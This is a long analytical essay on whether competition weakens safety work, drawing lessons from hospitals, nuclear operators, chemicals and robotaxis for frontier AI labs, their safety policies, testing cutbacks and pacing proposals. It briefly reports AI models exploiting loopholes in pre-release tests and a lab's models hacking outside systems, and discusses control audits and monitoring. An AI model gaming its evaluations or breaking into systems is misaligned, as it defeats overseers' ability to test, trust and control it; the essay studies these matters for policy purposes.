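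The price rule matters because a hospital that can't offer discounts can attract more patients only by improving care. Suppose the government pays £5,000 for an operation that costs the hospital £4,500, and the hospital treats 1,000 patients. Spending another £100 on each patient's care cuts its surplus per patient from £500 to £400, so the improvement pays for itself if it attracts more than 250 extra patients.

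If the hospital can negotiate its price with a buyer who doesn't see quality, it does better by lowering quality. It can spend £100 less on each patient, cut its price by £50, win more contracts and still make £50 more on each operation.

American evidence also suggests that competition can save lives when the payer sets the price. Kessler and McClellan's *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?* (1999) studied heart attack patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, which pays hospitals at regulated rates. From 1991, patients in the least competitive quarter of areas were 1.46 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the most competitive quarter, and their treatment cost about 8 percent more. In the 1980s, competition made treatment more expensive, with only weak signs of better health.

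Kessler and McClellan link part of the change to the growth of insurers that bargain with hospitals over cost and treatment. These insurers are expert buyers, unlike most patients. The same hospitals also negotiated prices for privately insured patients, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of fixed prices.

Their study also shows how easily a researcher can get this question wrong. Researchers commonly measure competition by drawing a circle around each hospital that includes most of its patients, then counting the rivals inside. Good hospitals attract patients from further away, so their circles are bigger and they appear to face more competition. Kessler and McClellan instead predicted where patients would go, mainly from how far they lived from each hospital. The common method would have made competition appear to raise costs throughout the period.

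### How strong is the hospital evidence?

The benefit of England's second hospital market is more disputed than the harm of its first. In *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?*, Bevan and Skellern (2011) point out that an ambulance normally takes a heart attack patient to the nearest suitable hospital, whereas hospitals were competing for planned operations. They also found no significant relation between a hospital's overall death rate and how much its hernia and hip patients benefited from surgery. A national programme to improve heart care was under way at the same time, though Gaynor and his co-authors tried to allow for it and still found a benefit.

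A longer study, *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* (Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues, 2018), found less benefit among nearly 600,000 emergency patients from 2002 to 2010. Giving patients a choice of hospital reduced deaths after hip fractures by 0.62 percentage points, from an average of 3.5 percent, but the confidence interval extended almost to zero. There was no significant effect for heart attacks or strokes. The paper also cites work in which competition slightly worsened results for planned hip and knee replacements, where patients could actually choose their hospital.

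So it is uncertain whether competition at fixed prices improved English hospitals, but there is much less evidence that it harmed them in the way competition on price had.

Like the hospitals of the 1990s, AI companies set their own prices, and their customers can compare price and speed far more easily than safety.

### Nuclear plants in a competitive market

Around the turn of the century, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed at reactors that were sold and at those that weren't. It found that safety improved after the sales and that the plants produced more electricity. *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no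 worse* (Hausman, 2014) concludes more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved.

The likely reason is that an unsafe reactor often can't run. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in revenue each day it is off, and saves little on fuel. If a fault shuts it down for three weeks, the owner loses about $20 million. A regulated utility could often recover such losses from its customers, so it had less reason to fear them.

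This incentive leads owners to address faults that would stop a plant, but gives them little reason to fix a weakness that has no effect for thirty years and then contributes to a meltdown. It is also weaker for an owner who expects to close an ageing plant soon and so has less future revenue to protect. Hausman notes that some American plants may struggle to stay profitable in the longer run.

### How nuclear operators police each other

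The new owners also joined an industry that was already inspecting itself. American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They did so because they recognized that any one utility's actions affected all of them, according to a description published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The political scientist Joseph Rees made the same point in the title of his book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*.

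INPO sends teams of its own staff and experienced people from other operators to each plant. Its standards go beyond what the law requires. The operators help write them, but INPO makes the final decision.

When an evaluation finds a problem, INPO follows up with the company's managers and then, if necessary, with its board, according to slides presented at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Under this pressure, executives can lose their jobs or a company can decide to shut down a plant. INPO's ratings also affect what an operator pays for insurance, so a bad rating costs the operator money even if nothing goes wrong.

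INPO didn't have this authority from the start. Some members challenged it during its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that made it stronger. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its success partly to the involvement of chief executives and its independence from its members. His slides also list its concentration on nuclear safety "and nothing else".

INPO keeps its reports confidential, so operators can be frank with inspectors, but the public can't check the results. Much of the praise for INPO comes from people who worked in the industry. Rees wrote as an outsider, and his publisher describes the success of self-regulation as surprising. Nobody can compare members with non-members, because the whole American industry belongs. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the later improvement INPO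 caused.

INPO works alongside the NRC, a regulator with the legal power to close a plant. In *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary*, the Union of Concerned Scientists opposes replacing the government's engineering inspections with industry self-assessments, which it believes would endanger the public. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a White House commission considered recommending a similar institute for offshore drilling, but only in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported. The arrangement was still in place in 2026, when the NRC published its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which it had prepared with INPO.

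### Why the chemical industry's programme did less

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also followed a disaster that hurt every company in the business. It calmed investors after later accidents, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their toxic emissions more slowly than other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join.

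*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) compared plants owned by members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with similar plants owned by non-members. Membership raised air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent.

In a companion study, however, the same two economists found that the programme reduced accidents. Members apparently improved where failures hurt the company itself and were easy for everyone to see. An explosion injures a company's own workers, destroys its equipment and makes the news, whereas a slow release of chemicals mostly harms neighbours, who may never notice.

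The programme's most obvious difference from INPO was its lack of sanctions, as the title of King and Lenox's paper indicates. Without outside inspection, a company that ignored the rules risked little and could benefit from the programme's reputation without paying for the work. That would attract the companies with the most to hide. The industry later required outside certification.

Responsible Care also had a harder task than INPO. The nuclear industry had a few dozen operators with similar equipment, so an inspector from one plant could quickly understand another. Chemical companies were far more numerous, made thousands of different products and guarded their processes from competitors. When INPO began, its members mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by sharing their methods. Frontier AI labs are also few in number, but they compete directly and have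 secrets that would be valuable to their rivals.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a competitive AI market in which companies need permission to operate. In California they need one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run the cars and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. They must also report collisions, and the Department of Motor Vehicles publishes the reports.

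In 2023 Cruise, owned by General Motors, was competing with Alphabet's Waymo to expand in San Francisco. On October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

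Competition didn't prevent the accident and may have encouraged Cruise to expand too fast. But Cruise was punished, while Waymo kept its permits and took over much of the market, so each company had its own reason to be careful.

Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026. Waymo has an interest in the result, but researchers can check it against public crash reports. Because the comparison is with human drivers, it doesn't show whether Waymo would have been more careful without rivals.

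We can learn little about the rarest accidents even from 270 million miles of driving. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so at the national average we would expect only three or four deaths over that distance. With numbers that small, chance could hide a death rate well above or below the average. The problem is much worse for the catastrophes that AI researchers worry about, which a company might cause only once.

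California was able to stop the risky part of Waymo's driverless service before anyone was hurt and leave the rest alone, even though the cars had a good average record. On November 11, 2026, the state barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week.

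### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

Five conditions recur in these industries, though no industry fully meets all of them. Airlines stayed safe even though passengers couldn't judge their safety, and nuclear plants stayed safe with confidential inspections. In both industries, and among driverless car companies, somebody can inspect the business and stop it from operating. English hospitals had little outside inspection of quality in the 1990s and much more in the 2000s, so the fixed prices may not fully explain the difference between the two periods. The cases are too few and too different to show how much each condition contributes.

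Frontier AI partly meets some of the conditions that have helped standards hold under competition. Customers notice everyday mistakes but not missing safeguards against rare disasters. There are only a few leading labs, and a serious accident at one could bring new rules for all, but developers of open-weight models in other countries might escape those rules. The labs also have large future profits to protect, unless price cuts and customers' readiness to switch eliminate them.

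The other two conditions are mostly missing. A lab in the United States doesn't need a permit to release a general-purpose model, whereas Waymo needs one to put a car on the road. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised access to could do the inspecting in a system like INPO's. But so far a bad evaluation doesn't raise a lab's insurance premium or shut the lab down.

The marks below are judgements. "Partly" means that the condition holds for some companies, some risks or some buyers.

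| | Visible quality | Approval before sale | Few members, shared fate | Inspection backed by sanctions | Profit worth protecting | What happened to standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines after 1978 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Kept improving |
| English hospitals, 1990s | No | No | No | No | No | Fell where competition was strong |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Held, perhaps improved |
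| US nuclear power | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Held, probably improved |
| Chemicals under Responsible Care | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | More pollution, fewer accidents |
| Driverless cars in California | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Cruise failed, Waymo has a good record |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Disputed |

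## What has competition done to safety work at AI companies?

Evidence about safety work at AI companies comes from leaks, the companies' own documents, and current and former employees. No public record of this work is as complete as New York's data on emissions tests. The evidence covers how long companies test a model before release, whether they publish a safety report with it, how many people and how much money they put into safety, and what they promise in their written policies.

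### From six months of testing to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and other groups only days to test new models for dangers. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the story relied on eight people familiar with the matter and described the tests as less thorough than before. OpenAI had allowed six months to test GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which quotes a tester who called the new pace "reckless". Many outlets repeated the story but added little independent evidence.

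OpenAI had far more serious rivals in 2025 than in early 2023, so the drop is what we would expect if competition weakens safety work. But GPT-4 is a poor baseline because it was a big step beyond earlier models, while some later releases were refinements. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the story, says the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. Automated tests can repeat known checks in hours, but they are less likely to find a danger nobody thought to test for. OpenAI says it also continued slower investigations led by experts.

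Six months of testing would be hard to combine with the current pace of releases. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic have each released a flagship model about every 38 days on average. A company that tested each one for six months would have about five in testing at any time, and its customers would always use models half a year behind its newest.

The number of days a company spends testing is also a poor guide to how much it learns. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models now exploit loopholes in the tests, so a company could test for as long as before and learn less. For some dangers, testing before public release is too late, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

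### Releases without a safety report

Days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Goldman and Kahn write in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that other companies had published their reports months late or not at all. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told them that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful models.

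A company that publishes no report may still have run the tests and kept the results private, to save time or because the results were embarrassing. But a late report is of little use to customers. At the rate of turnover on Vercel's platform, a report published twelve weeks after a model's release comes out when three quarters of the model's use is already over.

Companies may also publish more for reasons unrelated to competition. In 2026 OpenAI published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Someone who counted only safety documents might mistakenly credit competition for disclosure that the law prompted.

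### Staff and spending

The accounts of OpenAI's shorter tests mention fewer resources but give no amounts. Even a good figure would be hard to interpret because the companies are growing so fast. If a company grows from 500 employees to 5,000 and its safety staff from 100 to 500, it has five times as many people working on safety, but they make up 10% of its staff instead of 20%.

Anthropic began as a group of researchers mainly concerned with safety and now has more than 5,000 employees. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Growth could plausibly have this effect, and competition is one reason to grow quickly, but five people's accounts aren't enough to establish how much safety work changed.

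Resignations are even harder to interpret, because the news covers researchers who leave in protest, not satisfied ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, said its staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". He said they believe no rival will act as responsibly as they will. If people at several companies believe this about their own company, each company has a reason to hurry even if nobody there cares about profit.

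Anthropic's origins show how this belief can add a competitor. Seven OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, according to former employees who spoke to Nolan. In most of the models of a race, adding a company increases the danger. The founders were betting that a more careful company would do enough good to outweigh the added danger.

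### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

Written policies give the most direct evidence that companies consider their rivals' safety work. On April 15, 2025, OpenAI updated the framework it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI warned in the update that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

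OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment. It would have to confirm first that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Suppose three companies each block 99 percent of dangerous requests, and one of them then releases a model that blocks only 60 percent. Under the last condition, the other two could drop to just above 60 percent. One company's cut can therefore spread to the others, though they can't go lower than that unless the first company cuts again. The condition about overall risk might prevent these cuts, but each company would be judging its own case and could argue that dangerous users already have the rival's model.

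The update also allowed OpenAI to release a model with "high" capability if its safeguards sufficiently reduced the danger. The company had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. It stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and planned to handle that risk through its usage rules and monitoring for misuse.

Experts disagreed about whether the new framework was weaker overall. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy to see an update but complained on X that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are trained further for a particular purpose. Others praised its clearer risk categories. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. The clause shows that OpenAI wanted room to respond to a careless rival,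 which is weaker evidence than a case where it did so.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models became more dangerous. Several later changes loosened the policy, though some new versions also added requirements.

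| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full reassessment after six months of improvements to a model instead of three | Frequent tests left less time for thorough ones |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The dangers at this level don't warrant it |
| February 2026 | No unilateral commitment to pause | A collective-action problem |

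The first two reasons are technical and may well be right. But the May 2025 change came in the same month that Anthropic first applied the security standard, so the change also made the standard easier to meet.

The third change, which took effect on February 24, 2026, was "driven by a collective action problem", according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

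Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition when it announced the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological weapons, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had moved slowly on safety, and some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. The RAND Corporation has judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

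Williams and Freund add in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Ambiguous tests strengthen that incentive.

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organization GovAI, point out that the change left all of Anthropic's existing safeguards in place and removed only promises about future ones. Those promises already had exceptions. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the 2024 version also allowed this if any rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, but they still see a loss, because a real pause would have been a costly and therefore believable warning to governments and other companies.

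The new policy also added requirements. Anthropic promised to report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and to publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. These additions led Williams and Freund to view the update more favourably. But Anthropic sets the goals itself and usually decides what outsiders see, and the policy requires an outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also have committed to a minimum level of staff or investment.

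### When Anthropic would still wait

In its February policy, Anthropic kept two commitments to delay, both of which depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

Under the first commitment, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if there is strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay for as long as it takes to match their precautions.

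The first commitment requires a clear lead, and leads in AI are short. The second is what a company in a stag hunt should offer, a promise to cooperate if everyone else does. But one careless rival cancels it, and having more rivals makes that more likely. Neither commitment applies in a close race with one careless company, where the models predict the most pressure to cut precautions.

Anthropic's argument depends on whether a careful company does more good by staying at the frontier than harm by speeding up the race. In Gan's scenario, one lab's near-pause lowers the probability of disaster by 18 percentage points. But all three labs are equally careful, so losing one from the frontier doesn't reduce safety research or influence. Anthropic believes that its own absence would greatly reduce both, though its rivals could make the same claim about theirs.

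### "Not a safe AI company"

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth much. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued that Anthropic had always given too little attention to present-day harms and was now dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. If she is right, the policy change is weaker evidence about the effects of competition, because Anthropic had less safety work for competition to undermine.

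The dispute grew as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. On November 18, 2026, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* that the signatories ranged from AI safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible.

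The Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of warning about AI systems that improve themselves while presenting such systems to investors as an advantage. It also accused the company of weakening its policy in February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

The second charge is correct. But *The MisAnthropic Statement* also accuses Anthropic of having "quietly" weakened its pledges, which is hard to reconcile with the long explanation Anthropic published the same day. The statement acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and it doesn't claim that Anthropic's safeguards are worse than theirs. It singles out Anthropic for using a reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions.

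Ten days later, Nolan quoted an Anthropic spokesperson who said the company had tried to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer, and remained true to its vision. That statement doesn't directly answer the three charges. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that in September, after Coxon resigned, the company had claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Both sides could be right, since a company can have better safeguards than its rivals and still take a risk that the public shouldn't accept.

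### Precautions that companies took anyway

Anthropic has also delayed a valuable product. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but judged the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability, to the public. Constantin (2026) reported in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months for safety. If he was counting up to Fable's release, the delay began in about February, before Mythos was announced.

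By the near-worst-case estimate based on Vercel's figures, a model delayed by four months loses about 86 percent of the use it would ever have had. Anthropic could still sell its older models in the meantime, but it gave up much more than it would have for a few extra days of tests. The delay may have been easier for Anthropic because it was ahead. When Fable came out, it had the highest score of any model on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger, so the delay fits the theory better than it might seem to. The US government ordered restrictions on Fable days after its release, so any later limits weren't purely the company's choice.

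Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies also took precautions in 2025, adding safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic says it put similar safeguards in place at reasonable cost. Companies can evidently adopt safeguards despite competition when the safeguards are fairly cheap and address a danger everyone recognizes. In February 2026 Anthropic kept its biological weapons safeguards but moved protection against theft by states, which is much more demanding, into its recommendations for the whole industry.

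Safety policies have also spread among rivals, as one would expect in a race to the top. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and 11 companies had followed by early 2026. California, New York and the European Union then based some of their legal requirements on these frameworks. But companies may also copy each other's retreats. Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding new reports as Anthropic did.

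Rival companies sometimes test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results. Each company was able to find the other's mistakes and had a commercial reason to look for them. But the tests didn't require either company to delay a release, since the models were already on sale.

Finally, a reputation for safety helps to sell AI. Anthropic's critics accept this when they accuse it of using that reputation to attract investors and staff. But the reputation may not depend on actual safety work. The chemical industry reassured investors with a programme whose members polluted more than other companies, and outsiders can see even less of what happens in an AI company than in a factory.

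### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies on their safety practices. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces its summer 2025 grades for how well seven companies had prepared to manage extreme risks from AI that matches or surpasses people. Anthropic got the highest grade, a D. Google DeepMind got a D−, and the other five failed.

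These grades show that the companies were poorly prepared, but not whether competition made them less prepared, because nobody graded them before the race began. The institute also has strong views. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said in April 2025 that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", and he later signed the statement against Anthropic. Anthropic's grade was the best, but it was still a D, so his signing was consistent with the grades. The companies' grades differ even though they compete in much the same market, so competition does not determine everything.

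Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, who rated competitive dynamics as severe a risk as dangerous AI capabilities, with an average of 3.49 out of 5 for each. The experts put the chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe within five years at 16.6 percent if companies and governments added no new precautions. With practical precautions, their estimate for competition was no higher than 10 percent, though five other risks exceeded that level. These are informed opinions about the future, so they don't show what competition has already done.

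### Why the cause is hard to establish

Researchers could compare structural biologists who feared losing a race with public consortia that had no such fear. AI has no similar comparison group, because every frontier lab is in the race. A nonprofit or university that trains smaller models would be a poor substitute, because its models need different tests.

Companies would have reasons to hurry even without rivals. A monopolist would still want revenue sooner, and managers who believe AI will cure diseases may think people will die if they delay. Safety work can also shrink because automated tests replace slow ones, or grow because a model becomes more dangerous. Competition increased while all of this was happening, so a simple comparison of 2023 with 2026 can't separate its effect from the others.

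Companies' own explanations are only weak evidence of competition's effects. Anthropic's statement that competition led it to drop its promise directly shows how its managers justified the decision. But a company that wanted to avoid a burdensome commitment for any reason could use its rivals as a respectable excuse. The conditional clauses are more convincing because they specify in advance which actions by a rival would change the company's own requirements.

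Most of the evidence also comes from people who chose what to reveal. Companies announce when they hold back a model but rarely when they shorten its tests, while people who leak information or resign mostly reveal failures. These biases work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to think they cancel out.

### What data would show the effect

The most useful data would be a log for every model, including those a company uses only internally. It would record which tests the company planned, when it expected to finish them, when it actually finished, and how much staff time and computing power it used. Including the plan gives each model its own baseline. If a company plans 30 days of testing and stops after 20, we can see from the log that it cut the work short, without having to compare a minor update with GPT-4.

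Researchers could then look at what companies do when a rival unexpectedly releases a model. If competition reduces safety work, companies should cut more of their planned safety work when such a release comes during testing than when there is none. The cuts should fall mainly on work that delays release. If safety research that doesn't delay anything shrinks just as much, a smaller budget is a more likely explanation than competition. The study of New York garages used older and newer cars for the same kind of comparison.

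Collecting enough cases would take time. At their 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together release about 19 flagship models a year. Suppose a rival's surprise interrupts half the tests, and the time cut from the plan typically varies by ten days between models. With a year of data, researchers could then detect only a difference of about nine days or more. Detecting a difference of four or five days would take about four years, or data from more companies.

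If a new law requires certain tests only for models above a size threshold, researchers could also compare models just above and just below it, provided that companies don't adjust the size of their models to avoid the rule. If companies respond to rivals' surprise releases by shortening tests for models below the threshold but not for those above it, that would be good evidence that competition reduces safety work and that the rule prevents this.

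## What would change the incentive to go fast?

Policies can change what a company expects to gain or lose by going faster. A pledge can make the company more confident that its rivals are being careful. A penalty lowers the reward for rushing past them, and liability makes the company pay for more of the harm it causes. Having fewer competitors leaves fewer companies that could overtake it. A common rule goes further because it limits every company at once. By December 2026, most of the measures AI companies had agreed to were pledges.

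### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump wants the federal government to use for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the accord calls for four layers of controls and audits:

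1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

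The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties, creates no legal duties and doesn't limit speed. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

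In a stag hunt, an accord like this could be enough, because audits and meetings can assure each company that the others are being careful. But as Gan points out, nobody has to publish the audit results, so a company may learn little about its rivals. In a prisoner's dilemma, even complete assurance wouldn't help, since the accord leaves the reward for rushing as large as before. American nuclear operators back their inspections with sanctions. The accord has no sanctions, and neither did the chemical industry's programme.

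Audits could still make each lab safer at a given speed. In Gan's scenario, if audits made safety research 25 percent more productive, the probability of disaster would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs didn't change their speed. But because speed would be less dangerous, the labs would raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent. This cancels about a quarter of the improvement, leaving the probability of disaster at 66 percent.

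The accord may do more to help when executives ignore safety warnings from inside their own company. Models of a race miss this problem because they treat each company as a single decision-maker. On the day of the signing, Basu writes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, a worried team could take such a warning to independent directors. Those directors answer to investors who may also want speed, but the warning would at least reach people other than the executives.

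### Proposals to set the pace

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, which they said the world lacked. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Common knowledge helps in a stag hunt because a manager who knows that rivals also want a way to slow down has more reason to expect them to cooperate.

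In a September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would admit outside evaluators. Second, democratic governments and companies would together govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. In November, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and let the government block risky training. He also proposed a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

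That wait addresses the benefit a company gets from using a model internally, which a delay in public release wouldn't affect. As a rough estimate from Gan's figures, a three-month wait would lower the probability of disaster from 75 to about 68 percent if it worked like an equal slowdown in research at every lab. The delays would add up over several generations of models.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people's abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need adequate safeguards before each increase in capability, and that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

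### What a limit on loss would measure

The yardstick comes from Pachocki's November 22 essay, reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The yardstick is based on *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers show the model text it has never seen and record the probability it gives to each word fragment that actually comes next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the *loss*. *Perplexity* expresses the same result as the number of equally likely fragments the model is in effect choosing between.

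*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) describes a proposal for labs to agree not to go below a certain loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, until their monitoring of AI behaviour has reached a specified milestone. OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. According to the article, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, the typical probability (geometric mean) that models assigned to the correct fragment of code rose from 37 to 47 percent.

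*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) acknowledges that loss can forecast how strong a model will be before the second stage of training begins. A limit could therefore stop a project before the most dangerous version of a model exists.

Kaplan objects to using loss as the limit because it misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more *reinforcement learning*, the second stage of training, which rewards a model for good answers. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, so a limit on loss alone would treat them as equals. If the limit stopped further pretraining, a lab would have just as much reason to go fast as before and could spend its computing power on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan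 thinks may be more dangerous.

These objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone. But Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as based on "loss and other measurements", so the two may disagree less than their essays suggest. Computing power alone would be an even worse measure. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, some far fewer. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a commentator at METR who thinks perplexity is a better guide than computing power, because much recent progress seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

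### How anyone would notice a breach

Under OpenAI's proposal, each lab would score itself. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of the company's essays names an outside verifier. Each lab also uses its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at one lab isn't comparable to a loss of 0.76 at another.

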